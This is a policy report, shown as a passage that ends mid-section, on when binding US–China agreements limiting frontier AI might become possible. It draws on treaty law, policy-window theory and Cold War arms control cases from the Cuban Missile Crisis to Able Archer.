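# When Binding International Agreements on AI Become Possible: Crises, Politics and Timing

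## What counts as a binding agreement on AI, and the argument that a crisis will produce one

A binding international agreement on AI is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law, unlike a declaration or a voluntary commitment. No such agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) in both the United States and China, the two countries that lead in building it. Governments have produced many non-binding documents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several, including the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a body of mostly rich countries), a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and a 2023 G7 code of conduct for developers. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman calls the international response as a whole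 "overwhelmingly non-binding".

A common view is that countries will reach an agreement on AI only after something goes badly wrong. How plausible that is depends on what counts as an agreement. News reports can use the word for a summit announcement, a hotline or a ratified treaty, and the treaty is by far the hardest to get.

### From negotiation to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), which diplomats completed in 1969, sets the rules for making treaties and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, for example, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations. A document's legal force depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference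 Guide*. Even a spoken promise from one foreign minister to another can bind their states if they meant it to.

Negotiation ends when the participating states adopt a text, which settles its form and content. All of them must agree, except at an international conference, where a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting is normally enough. The states then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, after which no state can change it alone. Signature is often enough to bind two countries to a routine agreement. More important treaties normally also need ratification, the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty it has signed. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

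A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that had signed a cap on the computing power used to train AI models would arguably breach this duty if it rushed through a training run above the cap before ratifying.

A treaty binds its parties from the date it enters into force. Two states can set that date as the day they exchange ratifications. A treaty among many states usually enters into force only after a fixed number have ratified it, and some treaties also require that those states include a certain category of state. Drafters could use such a requirement to make an AI treaty depend on both the United States and China. Entry into force can take years. The United Kingdom ratified the Vienna Convention in June 1971, but the convention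 did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999. To avoid the wait, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application.

### Treaties, executive agreements, declarations and channels

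Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A framework convention typically sets out broad obligations and leaves the specifics to later protocols, which makes it easier to join and less demanding at first.

In US usage, "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law. It covers only agreements that the president submits to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The president may then ratify the treaty.

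An executive agreement binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does, but the president concludes it without the Senate's two-thirds vote. The authority can come from an ordinary act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Most US international agreements are executive agreements. Senate-approved treaties account for less than 7 percent of the total since the era of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). In a modest example from arms control, the State Department has relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing statute to conclude executive agreements with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on testing how well laboratories analyse chemical samples. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding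 Instruments* (2026) lists this as one of several cases in which the department cited an existing treaty.

It is less clear whether a president could limit frontier AI by the same route, because courts have not settled which subjects, if any, must go to the Senate. Many agreements of either kind also need implementing laws before American courts can enforce them, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *International Law and Agreements*. An agreement aimed at private AI companies would probably need such laws.

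A political declaration creates no legal obligation. Governments like such declarations because they are quick to conclude. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments let it make political commitments "with minimal procedural or other requirements". These instruments can still put moral and political pressure on a government to comply, and they sometimes lay out the terms of a later binding agreement. The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, is a non-binding instrument that covers AI. Chesterman points out that states committed in it to bring their laws on digital technology into line with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

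A notification channel is a line over which governments warn each other of dangerous events. Either a binding or a non-binding text can create one. Its distinguishing feature is that it carries information and leaves each side free to act as before. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Superintelligence ordinarily refers only to AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

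In this report, a *substantive* agreement is one that at least the United States and China have accepted and whose obligations constrain how companies and governments build or use frontier AI. Both conditions are necessary because a strict treaty among fifty other states would leave most frontier development untouched, and a US–Chinese treaty that required only an annual meeting would not constrain AI at all. A cap on training compute would qualify, as would a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, even though the ban would limit only the use of AI.

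As of December 2026, the two governments have agreed on the incident channel and on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, neither of which restrains anyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement concerns how AI is used, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so outsiders cannot tell whether it creates any duty.

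### Why states might want an agreement, and why they lack one

Scholefield and colleagues collect the reasons researchers give for regulating AI internationally rather than only at home. Harm from AI does not stay inside the country whose developers caused it. Checking compliance probably takes foreign help, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Competition can also lead two states to neglect safety even if each would prefer that neither did, because a government that makes its own developers slow down risks losing ground to a rival that does not. The standard remedy for this problem is a mutual obligation, provided each side can check that the other complies.

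*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, is the fullest recent account of why no such obligation exists. It starts with the rivalry between the United States and China, whose leaders each see advanced AI as a possible source of strategic advantage that the other could not match. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits that it could choose to impose at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

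The point about Washington seems too hasty. A worried American government might want an agreement precisely because it could cover developers in China, who are beyond the reach of American law. The point holds up better as a description of the present administration. In November 2026 Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

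Private developers are the next obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of $527 billion for the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies. By comparison, the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Regulators therefore lack the computers and staff to examine frontier models independently and often rely on what developers choose to report. Chesterman notes that states still control markets and strategic inputs, as US export controls on advanced chips have shown. But private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Because a treaty binds states, not firms, each government would have to turn its promise into rules for companies that know far more about the technology than it does.

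International institutions cannot compensate for this. The UN generally cannot override its members on technology, and because it usually decides by consensus, its texts tend towards what the least willing member will accept. Meanwhile, the United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization.

The last barrier in the Chatham House account is that governments do not agree on the facts. They can hardly negotiate limits without a shared assessment of the risk, and enforcement breaks down if the parties dispute whether anyone has complied. Companies run most of the technical tests of AI models themselves and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Trust in scientific and public institutions, which might otherwise settle such disputes, has fallen across democracies.

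Part of this account is already out of date. In March 2026 the Chatham House researchers still called AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers, though they expected that to change within 24 months. About six months later, Trump and Xi launched the dialogue on AI and agreed on the incident channel at their Washington summit. Leaders' attention does not obviously weaken the other barriers, and rivalry may well intensify.

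### The argument from crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens the people who would normally block them, and makes coordination look like the solution. This opening, which political scientists, following John Kingdon, call a policy window, is brief and closes as attention moves on and established interests recover. What governments achieve in that time depends on how they frame the event, whether someone has recognised authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore advise having treaty texts ready beforehand. Chesterman writes more bluntly that major change in the institutions of global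 order "requires crisis", as when the League of Nations came out of the First World War and the United Nations out of the Second.

Strictly, these are claims about what a crisis makes possible, or about what large changes need. Chesterman could be right that there will be no new order without a crisis even if most crises produce nothing. The popular version is stronger because it predicts that a crisis *will* bring an agreement. For an alarming event to lead to a substantive agreement that works, something like the following premises must all hold for the same episode.

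1. **An alarming event, or a change of belief without one, comes in time.** The event might be a disaster, a near miss or a demonstration of what AI can do. Officials and voters might also become alarmed gradually, through argument and accumulating evidence.

2. **Governments read it as a shared danger, not as a prize or a domestic fault.** Leaders in both Washington and Beijing have to conclude that the same thing could happen to them and that neither can prevent it alone. They must not conclude instead that AI is powerful enough to be worth winning, or that one careless company or country is to blame.

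3. **The leaders then in power are willing and able to commit.** Being able to commit includes, in the American case, finding either 67 votes in a full Senate or a legal basis for an executive agreement.

4. **They can deal on AI despite their other quarrels.** Either relations between the two countries are good enough, or both governments manage to keep AI apart from disputes such as the one over Taiwan.

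5. **A workable text and a forum are at hand.** Someone has drafted obligations that both sides could accept and check, and there is a place to negotiate them before attention moves elsewhere.

6. **An agreement can still restrain AI when it takes effect.** The date that counts here is entry into force, or provisional application if the parties agree to it. Developers go on working between the signing and that date, and the premise is that they will not by then have passed the point after which no agreement could prevent the harm.

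## Policy windows: theories of when governments can change course

The argument from crisis works only if all its premises hold during the same episode, so it depends heavily on timing. Political scientists have studied this kind of timing since the 1980s, mostly within single governments. Their best-known account is the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) after studying why the US federal government took up some ideas and ignored others.

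### Kingdon's three streams

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, developing solutions and choosing one as three separate streams of government activity that run at the same time. He thought it misleading to describe them as steps in that order, because attention moves to the next problem before anyone can work out a serious solution to the last one.

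The *problem stream* holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. A condition becomes a problem when somebody persuades officials to see it as one. This is easier when an indicator changes suddenly. A jump in unemployment from 6 to 10 percent, for example, is bigger news than a rate that has stood at 10 percent for years. Evidence that an existing programme has failed also helps, as does a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible and harmful event that the public and officials notice at the same time. Kingdon held that even major events fade from a crowded agenda unless they confirm a worry that people already had.

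In the *policy stream*, civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists circulate proposals, often for years. Most are dropped. Those that last tend to be technically feasible, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values and likely to win support from elected politicians. Kingdon called the process of redrafting and persuasion "softening". It takes so long that it usually has to happen before the event that creates demand for a proposal.

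The *politics stream* consists of changes of government, the balance of organised interests and the national mood. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean what politicians believe the public feels, which may differ from what polls show.

In Kingdon's terms, a policy window is open when the three streams can join. Kingdon called the people or groups who join them policy entrepreneurs. They promote a ready proposal and look for the moment to get it adopted. After a crisis, they must show that it fits the problem people are talking about, and after an election, that it fits the new government's programme. This only puts the proposal on the agenda. A politician in office then has to build a majority for it, typically with concessions and package deals. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) treats this stage as a further "decision window".

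Scholars disagree about whether a better solution can open a window by itself. Herweg and colleagues think windows open only in the problem or politics streams, while Cairney and Zahariadis think one can also open when a proposal becomes more acceptable. For AI, the question is whether a breakthrough in verification could start negotiations or would only help governments that already wanted to negotiate.

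Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* lists several reasons, including that the crisis passes, the problem appears to be fixed, key people leave, or no single proposal wins out. Outside events can also close a window. In Ireland, an expert group developed a plan for diabetes care, but by the time it was ready, a recession had begun to shrink health budgets, according to *Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland*.

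### Other accounts of sudden change

Kingdon's framework allows many kinds of event to open a window. Thomas Birkland examined these events more closely in *After Disaster*, comparing the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The highly visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already polarised. On his account, equally alarming events can have very different results depending on how visible the harm is and how entrenched the opposing camps are. An AI incident that consisted of stolen files or a worrying test result would be more like Three Mile Island, because its effects would be hard to see.

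Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused more on the long quiet periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policy that barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal at once. In the quiet periods, a small group of insiders controls an issue and maintains its favourable image. Change comes when critics spread a more negative image and take the issue to courts, committees or levels of government that the insiders do not control. American nuclear power is one of their main cases, and its image had worsened well before Three Mile Island. So this theory, unlike Birkland's, leads us to expect large changes even without a disaster to trigger them. It also implies that years without policy change on AI are only weak evidence that change will never come.

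Historians and comparative political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a similar idea, but pay more attention to what follows. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Those choices then become hard to reverse. In 1945, for example, the victorious powers gave themselves a veto in the UN Security Council that also covers amendments to the UN Charter, and they still hold it. The theory predicts that a badly used window can be worse than none, because a weak agreement, or a decision to race, may shape what is possible for decades. Kingdon's framework mostly leaves out this risk, since in his account those who miss a window can wait for the next.

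### Two capitals at once

These theories all grew out of national politics, where a president or a parliamentary majority can eventually decide. No one can decide for both the United States and China, so an agreement between them requires policy windows to be open in both countries at the same time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington and Beijing are each receptive to a binding limit on frontier AI 20 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both would then be receptive 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), or less than five months in a decade. If each government's windows open and close at random and last six months on average, joint windows would last only three months on average, because they end as soon as either side loses interest. A joint window would open about every six years.

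Independence is the questionable assumption, since one event can alarm both governments. Suppose (still inventing) that the effects of some shared shock are present 10 percent of the time, and that each government is receptive 80 percent of the time while they last. To keep each government's overall figure at 20 percent, its receptiveness in normal times has to be about 13 percent. Both are then receptive

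0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.133 × 0.133 ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percent of the time. The shock has doubled the overlap without making either government more receptive on average. If the two moved in perfect step the overlap would be 20 percent. It can also fall below 4 percent, all the way to zero, if the events that frighten one government encourage the other.

It therefore matters more whether an incident would open windows in Washington and Beijing at the same time than how much it would frighten either. Herweg and colleagues hypothesise that officials in autocracies have less reason to report a problem caused by their own government's policy, and that a leader who controls the media can ignore it for longer. They also hypothesise that a threat to the regime's stability should open a window quickly, and that the leader's support matters more than anything else. If they are right, an accident at a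 Chinese laboratory might do less to change policy in Beijing than the same accident abroad. But Beijing could see an accident in America as an American failing. The most promising shock would be one that neither government is to blame for and that either could suffer next.

Independence also fails for a reason unrelated to shocks. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which each leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with domestic groups whose support the deal needs. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements those groups would accept, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. An American president who needs the votes of 67 senators has a smaller win-set than one who can use an executive agreement.

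Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant but, in Putnam's phrase, "let himself be pushed". The governments kept nearly all their promises.

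The Bonn case suggests that the 4 percent figure may be too pessimistic, because negotiation can make a government receptive. The Bonn deal needed only a sluggish world economy that everyone agreed was in trouble, not a sudden disaster. But the countries were allies or close partners, and they promised economic policies that each could adopt without exposing military secrets. A minority in Beijing that favoured limits on AI would find it much riskier to enlist American pressure.

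The remaining difficulty is finishing an agreement before the window closes. When British schools closed in March 2020, the UK's four governments had weeks to replace the summer exams, and when the replacement failed in August they had days to find another, according to *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*. They fell back on the only other option they had considered, teachers' own grades. Treaties normally take far longer. The Council of Europe's members negotiated their AI convention from 2022 to 2024. Iran and six world powers took about twenty months to turn their interim nuclear deal of November 2013 into the final one of July 2015. An average joint window in the invented example would have closed long before either text was finished. The naval powers, however, completed the Washington Naval Treaty within three months in 1921–22.

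The comparison is a bit crude, because diplomats can keep working after the public has lost interest, and governments need to be fully receptive mainly when they open talks, sign and ratify. But those moments may be years apart, and a shock that prompts both sides to open talks may be forgotten by the time they ratify. This is the main theoretical reason for preparing texts in advance.

### ChatGPT and the missing stream

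OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was a capability demonstration, an event that shows what a technology can do whether or not it harms anyone. The policy analyst Anton Leicht recounts in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a policy window and worked hard to use it.

Efforts to govern AI produced several gains but did not come close to a substantive international agreement. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and the EU passed its AI Act. But President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed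 safety duties on developers of the largest models.

The problem stream was only partly ready. Officials were paying attention to ChatGPT, but it had caused no visible disaster, and they could see it as an opportunity as easily as a danger. Many had been primed to see an opportunity. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents mentioned ethics often, but the events and indicators they discussed were overwhelmingly about economic gains and geopolitical competition. If Kingdon was right that events work by confirming existing worries, ChatGPT largely confirmed Washington's worry about falling behind.

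The policy stream was also weak, since no treaty text with workable inspections had been through years of softening. But politics was the stream most clearly missing. SB 1047 was a finished bill that passed the legislature and still failed to become law. Leicht thinks the safety institutes succeeded largely because they imposed few burdens and so provoked little organised opposition. In the same period, governments that wanted a binding text on AI and human rights produced one, the Council of Europe's convention. A treaty limiting frontier AI would have been much harder to draft, but neither the US nor the Chinese government was asking for one.

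More attention to AI may even have hurt the summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that extending them beyond advanced AI could draw in many more companies and tie the summits up in disputes like those over social media. The series had broadened by February 2025, when the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and Britain and the United States declined to sign its declaration. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the summits because other governments started to care about AI and had their own priorities.

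### Leicht's case against preventive agreements

In that later essay, Leicht makes the larger claim that preventive agreements, concluded before AI has done serious damage, are nearly impossible. He thinks advocates mistake a conflict of interests for a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve. He gives the same reasons as Chatham House for American indifference and for both powers' dislike of inspections. He adds that middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to force an agreement, and that the two big powers would see any attempt as a ploy to catch up.

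His most original point is that governments recognize the importance of AI in stages, and at each stage they change their minds about what kind of issue it is. The EU AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over. They had little reason to trust compromises that officials had reached under different priorities, and the act almost failed. Treaty talks lasting several years would span more than one such change, so a text drafted about jobs or deepfakes might be worthless by the time leaders were worried about weapons. This is a problem for Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready, because a solution prepared in advance can stop matching what leaders are worried about.

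Leicht expects narrow, reactive deals instead. His model is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which dealt with one danger from one country.

The best reply is that much of this is right, but the line between preventive and reactive agreements is questionable. Leicht counts the Iran deal as reactive because the world already knew what nuclear weapons could do, yet the deal was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb it did not have. By that standard, a treaty to stop much more capable AI would also be reactive if serious harm from weaker systems had prompted it. His argument then rules out only agreements that rest on forecasts alone, a narrower claim than it first appears. The main question is then whether a warning shot (an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable to decision-makers) comes early enough. Leicht conceded in his 2024 article that his view is less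 persuasive if AI's abilities jump without one.

Incentives also depend on beliefs. The US–China dialogue and incident channel suggest that leaders can change their minds about AI fairly quickly, though they have not yet done so about limiting it. Leicht's case looks strong as an account of 2025, but its prediction that the incentives may never align relies too heavily on that year's governments.

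### Whether anyone can see a window coming

Critics have long complained that the literature uses policy windows as a *deus ex machina*, inferring that a window was open from the fact that a policy changed. Cairney and Zahariadis take the complaint seriously and admit that the field cannot fully explain how to tell that a window has opened. The framework's popularity has not helped. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework's main texts, but only 334 that applied it. They also report that scholars often use its terms in different senses.

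The ChatGPT case has the same weakness. One can say that a window opened, because governments created safety institutes, or that none did, because they signed no treaty. A window opens for a particular policy, so an analyst who names the policy afterwards can hardly be wrong. A fair test would require naming the policy and defining an open window in advance, then also counting the windows that led to nothing. In an article he last revised a month before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff said that the window for American AI policy had not yet closed. That was a reasonable judgment, but he gave no date and did not indicate how large a change was possible.

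Some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by elections and annual budgets. Kingdon's framework cannot supply a date or a probability for the others. It also does not address whether an agreement would take effect too late to restrain AI. It is better at predicting when an agreement will not happen. If neither US nor Chinese leaders want limits, or if nobody has worked out limits that both could accept, even a terrible incident should not produce a substantive agreement. A binding US–Chinese cap on training compute would be good evidence that Kingdon was wrong if it were signed within weeks of an incident and based on an idea that no specialist had circulated beforehand.

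## Nuclear crises and the arms control agreements that followed

The Cold War provides the best evidence that a frightening event can lead rival powers to bind themselves. The usual example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, but three other cases come up often enough to examine too. The table shows the time from each shock to signature, or to an agreed text in the Indian case, where nobody signed a treaty. It also gives the year by which someone had proposed the central idea.

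| Shock | Agreement | Time between | Idea proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, 20 June 1963 | 8 months | 1958 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 months | 1959 |
| China's first nuclear test, 16 October 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1 July 1968 | 3 years 8 months | 1959 |
| India's first nuclear test, 18 May 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, September 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1971 |
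| Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 8 December 1987 | 4 years 1 month | 1981 |

Only the two agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis came within a year of the crisis that preceded them. In every row of the table, the idea for the agreement is older than the crisis, as Kingdon would have expected. It is harder to tell whether the agreements would have come without the crises.

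### Cuba and the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and war looked possible until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Some messages between the two men took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets intended, as Steven Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020).

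Both governments had already suggested a direct link. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each included better communication between leaders in a draft disarmament treaty in 1962, months before the crisis. The Soviet Union, however, offered it only as part of a programme for general disarmament. In December the United States proposed adopting the link by itself. The Soviet Union accepted the following April, and the two governments signed the agreement in June.

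This is the clearest case of a crisis causing an agreement, since it is hard to see what else would have made Moscow take the link out of its package that winter. The agreement also required very little of either side, which only had to install teletype equipment on its own territory and gave up no weapons.

Steven Miller stresses that a hotline can be used to threaten as easily as to reassure. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages while they worked towards a ceasefire. In one, Premier Alexei Kosygin warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria.

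Hotlines do not reliably lead to stronger agreements. The test ban came less than seven weeks after the first hotline agreement, but diplomats had been working on it separately for years. The United States and China agreed on a hotline in 1998 and still have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Their September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that a treaty on AI will follow.

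### Fallout, inspections and the test ban

Demand for a test ban began with a different shock, the 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That year India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and public protest grew.

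Test ban negotiations opened in Geneva in October 1958, alongside a voluntary pause in testing. The pause took seven months to arrange, and the nuclear powers used the time for what CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "many hurried tests". By the spring of 1960 negotiators had the outline of a treaty, but their leaders still had to decide how many inspections each country would accept and how long a pause on small underground tests should last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of settling these questions at that month's Paris summit. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing and Kennedy soon followed. Both crises set back the test ban, although a later one helped it.

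The dispute over inspections was partly technical. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in its atmosphere, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, at first twenty times a year and later eight to ten. Khrushchev usually offered three visits a year, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again after the Cuban missile crisis. By then Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The two governments had just come close to nuclear war and were only a few inspections a year apart, but they still did not agree. Khrushchev later explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

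The governments then avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had drafted a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could check compliance with its own instruments. Khrushchev rejected this partial ban until late spring 1963, when secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy improved the mood. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* dates the start of the Moscow talks to 15 July. Two days later the Americans gave up a clause on peaceful explosions in return for a right to withdraw, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

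There is a fairly good case for crediting the Cuban missile crisis with the arms control that followed. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). The messages in which he and Khrushchev ended the crisis already mentioned arms control, and Khrushchev then accepted most of a text he had rejected before it.

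But he kept refusing it for more than six months afterwards, and China gave both leaders another motive. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would slow or isolate the Chinese bomb programme. His envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to make China look like the only country unwilling to cooperate. The crisis probably hastened a partial ban that years of fallout and drafting had already made possible. Without those years, the two frightened leaders probably could not have produced much more than the hotline in nine months.

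Kennedy also needed the Senate's consent. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed the treaty there, so he accepted their conditions, which included continued underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963, less than a year after the crisis.

The concession greatly limited the treaty's effect on the arms race, which continued as underground tests became routine. The State Department, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The treaty did much more to reduce fallout, because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China continued. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American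 deaths. Governments had banned the tests that frightened voters and that they could monitor from a distance.

### China, India and the rules against proliferation

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, demonstrated a new capability but set off no military confrontation. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other countries signed the NPT in July 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other parties to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry.

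A nonproliferation treaty was also proposed before the shock of the Chinese nuclear test. Ireland brought a resolution for one to the UN in 1959, and the US arms control agency was arguing for one shortly before the test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a step towards a German bomb.

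Nicholas Miller argues in a draft paper, *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015), that China's test led Washington to drop this plan. Until then, American officials thought they could tolerate nuclear weapons in some friendly countries while opposing them in hostile ones. Because China was poor and the first country in its region to get the bomb, its success suggested that many others could build one and that some of its neighbours would feel they had to. If each new nuclear state was likely to produce several more, choosing between friends and enemies made little sense, and a rule for every country looked better.

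Other political scientists see different motives. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent because they had watched France and China become more independent with the bomb. Dane Swango thinks the real targets were West Germany and India. Nicholas Miller's account fits the timing best, though not perfectly. The Multilateral Force was fading by August 1965, but serious drafting of the treaty did not begin until 1967, and the joint draft of August 1967 still had no text on inspections. The test may have changed American policy within a year, but it took almost three more years to turn that policy into a treaty.

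The NPT was also easy for the superpowers to support because it mainly restricted other countries. They promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and did not have to admit inspectors to their own weapons plants. This weakens Finke's argument that strong belief in the nuclear danger led NPT members to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive, since the states with the largest arsenals did not have to accept any. Washington and Beijing could follow this precedent by agreeing to keep the most advanced AI from everyone else, but that would not limit the race between them.

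India's test in 1974 exposed a narrower weakness. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, but it had never joined the NPT and so did not violate it. In 1975, seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London. They included the Soviet Union and France, which was also outside the NPT. By September 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and had agreed on guidelines for what its members would sell and under what safeguards.

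The exporters' response is easier to attribute to a shock than the NPT is, because they were closing the gap that India had used. They could also build on the work of a committee that had been discussing since 1971 which exports should require inspections. But the group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is a political arrangement and creates no obligations under international law. After publishing the guidelines in 1978, its members did not meet in full again until 1991, when worry about Iraq's purchases revived their interest.

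### Able Archer and the INF Treaty

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons after an imagined Soviet invasion of Western Europe. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people, and the United States was about to station new intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe.

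How close the exercise came to causing a war is still disputed. CIA analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Nate Jones, a historian of the episode, rejects that judgment on the basis of later documents. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board's report was not public until the National Security Archive (2015) obtained it after a twelve-year effort.

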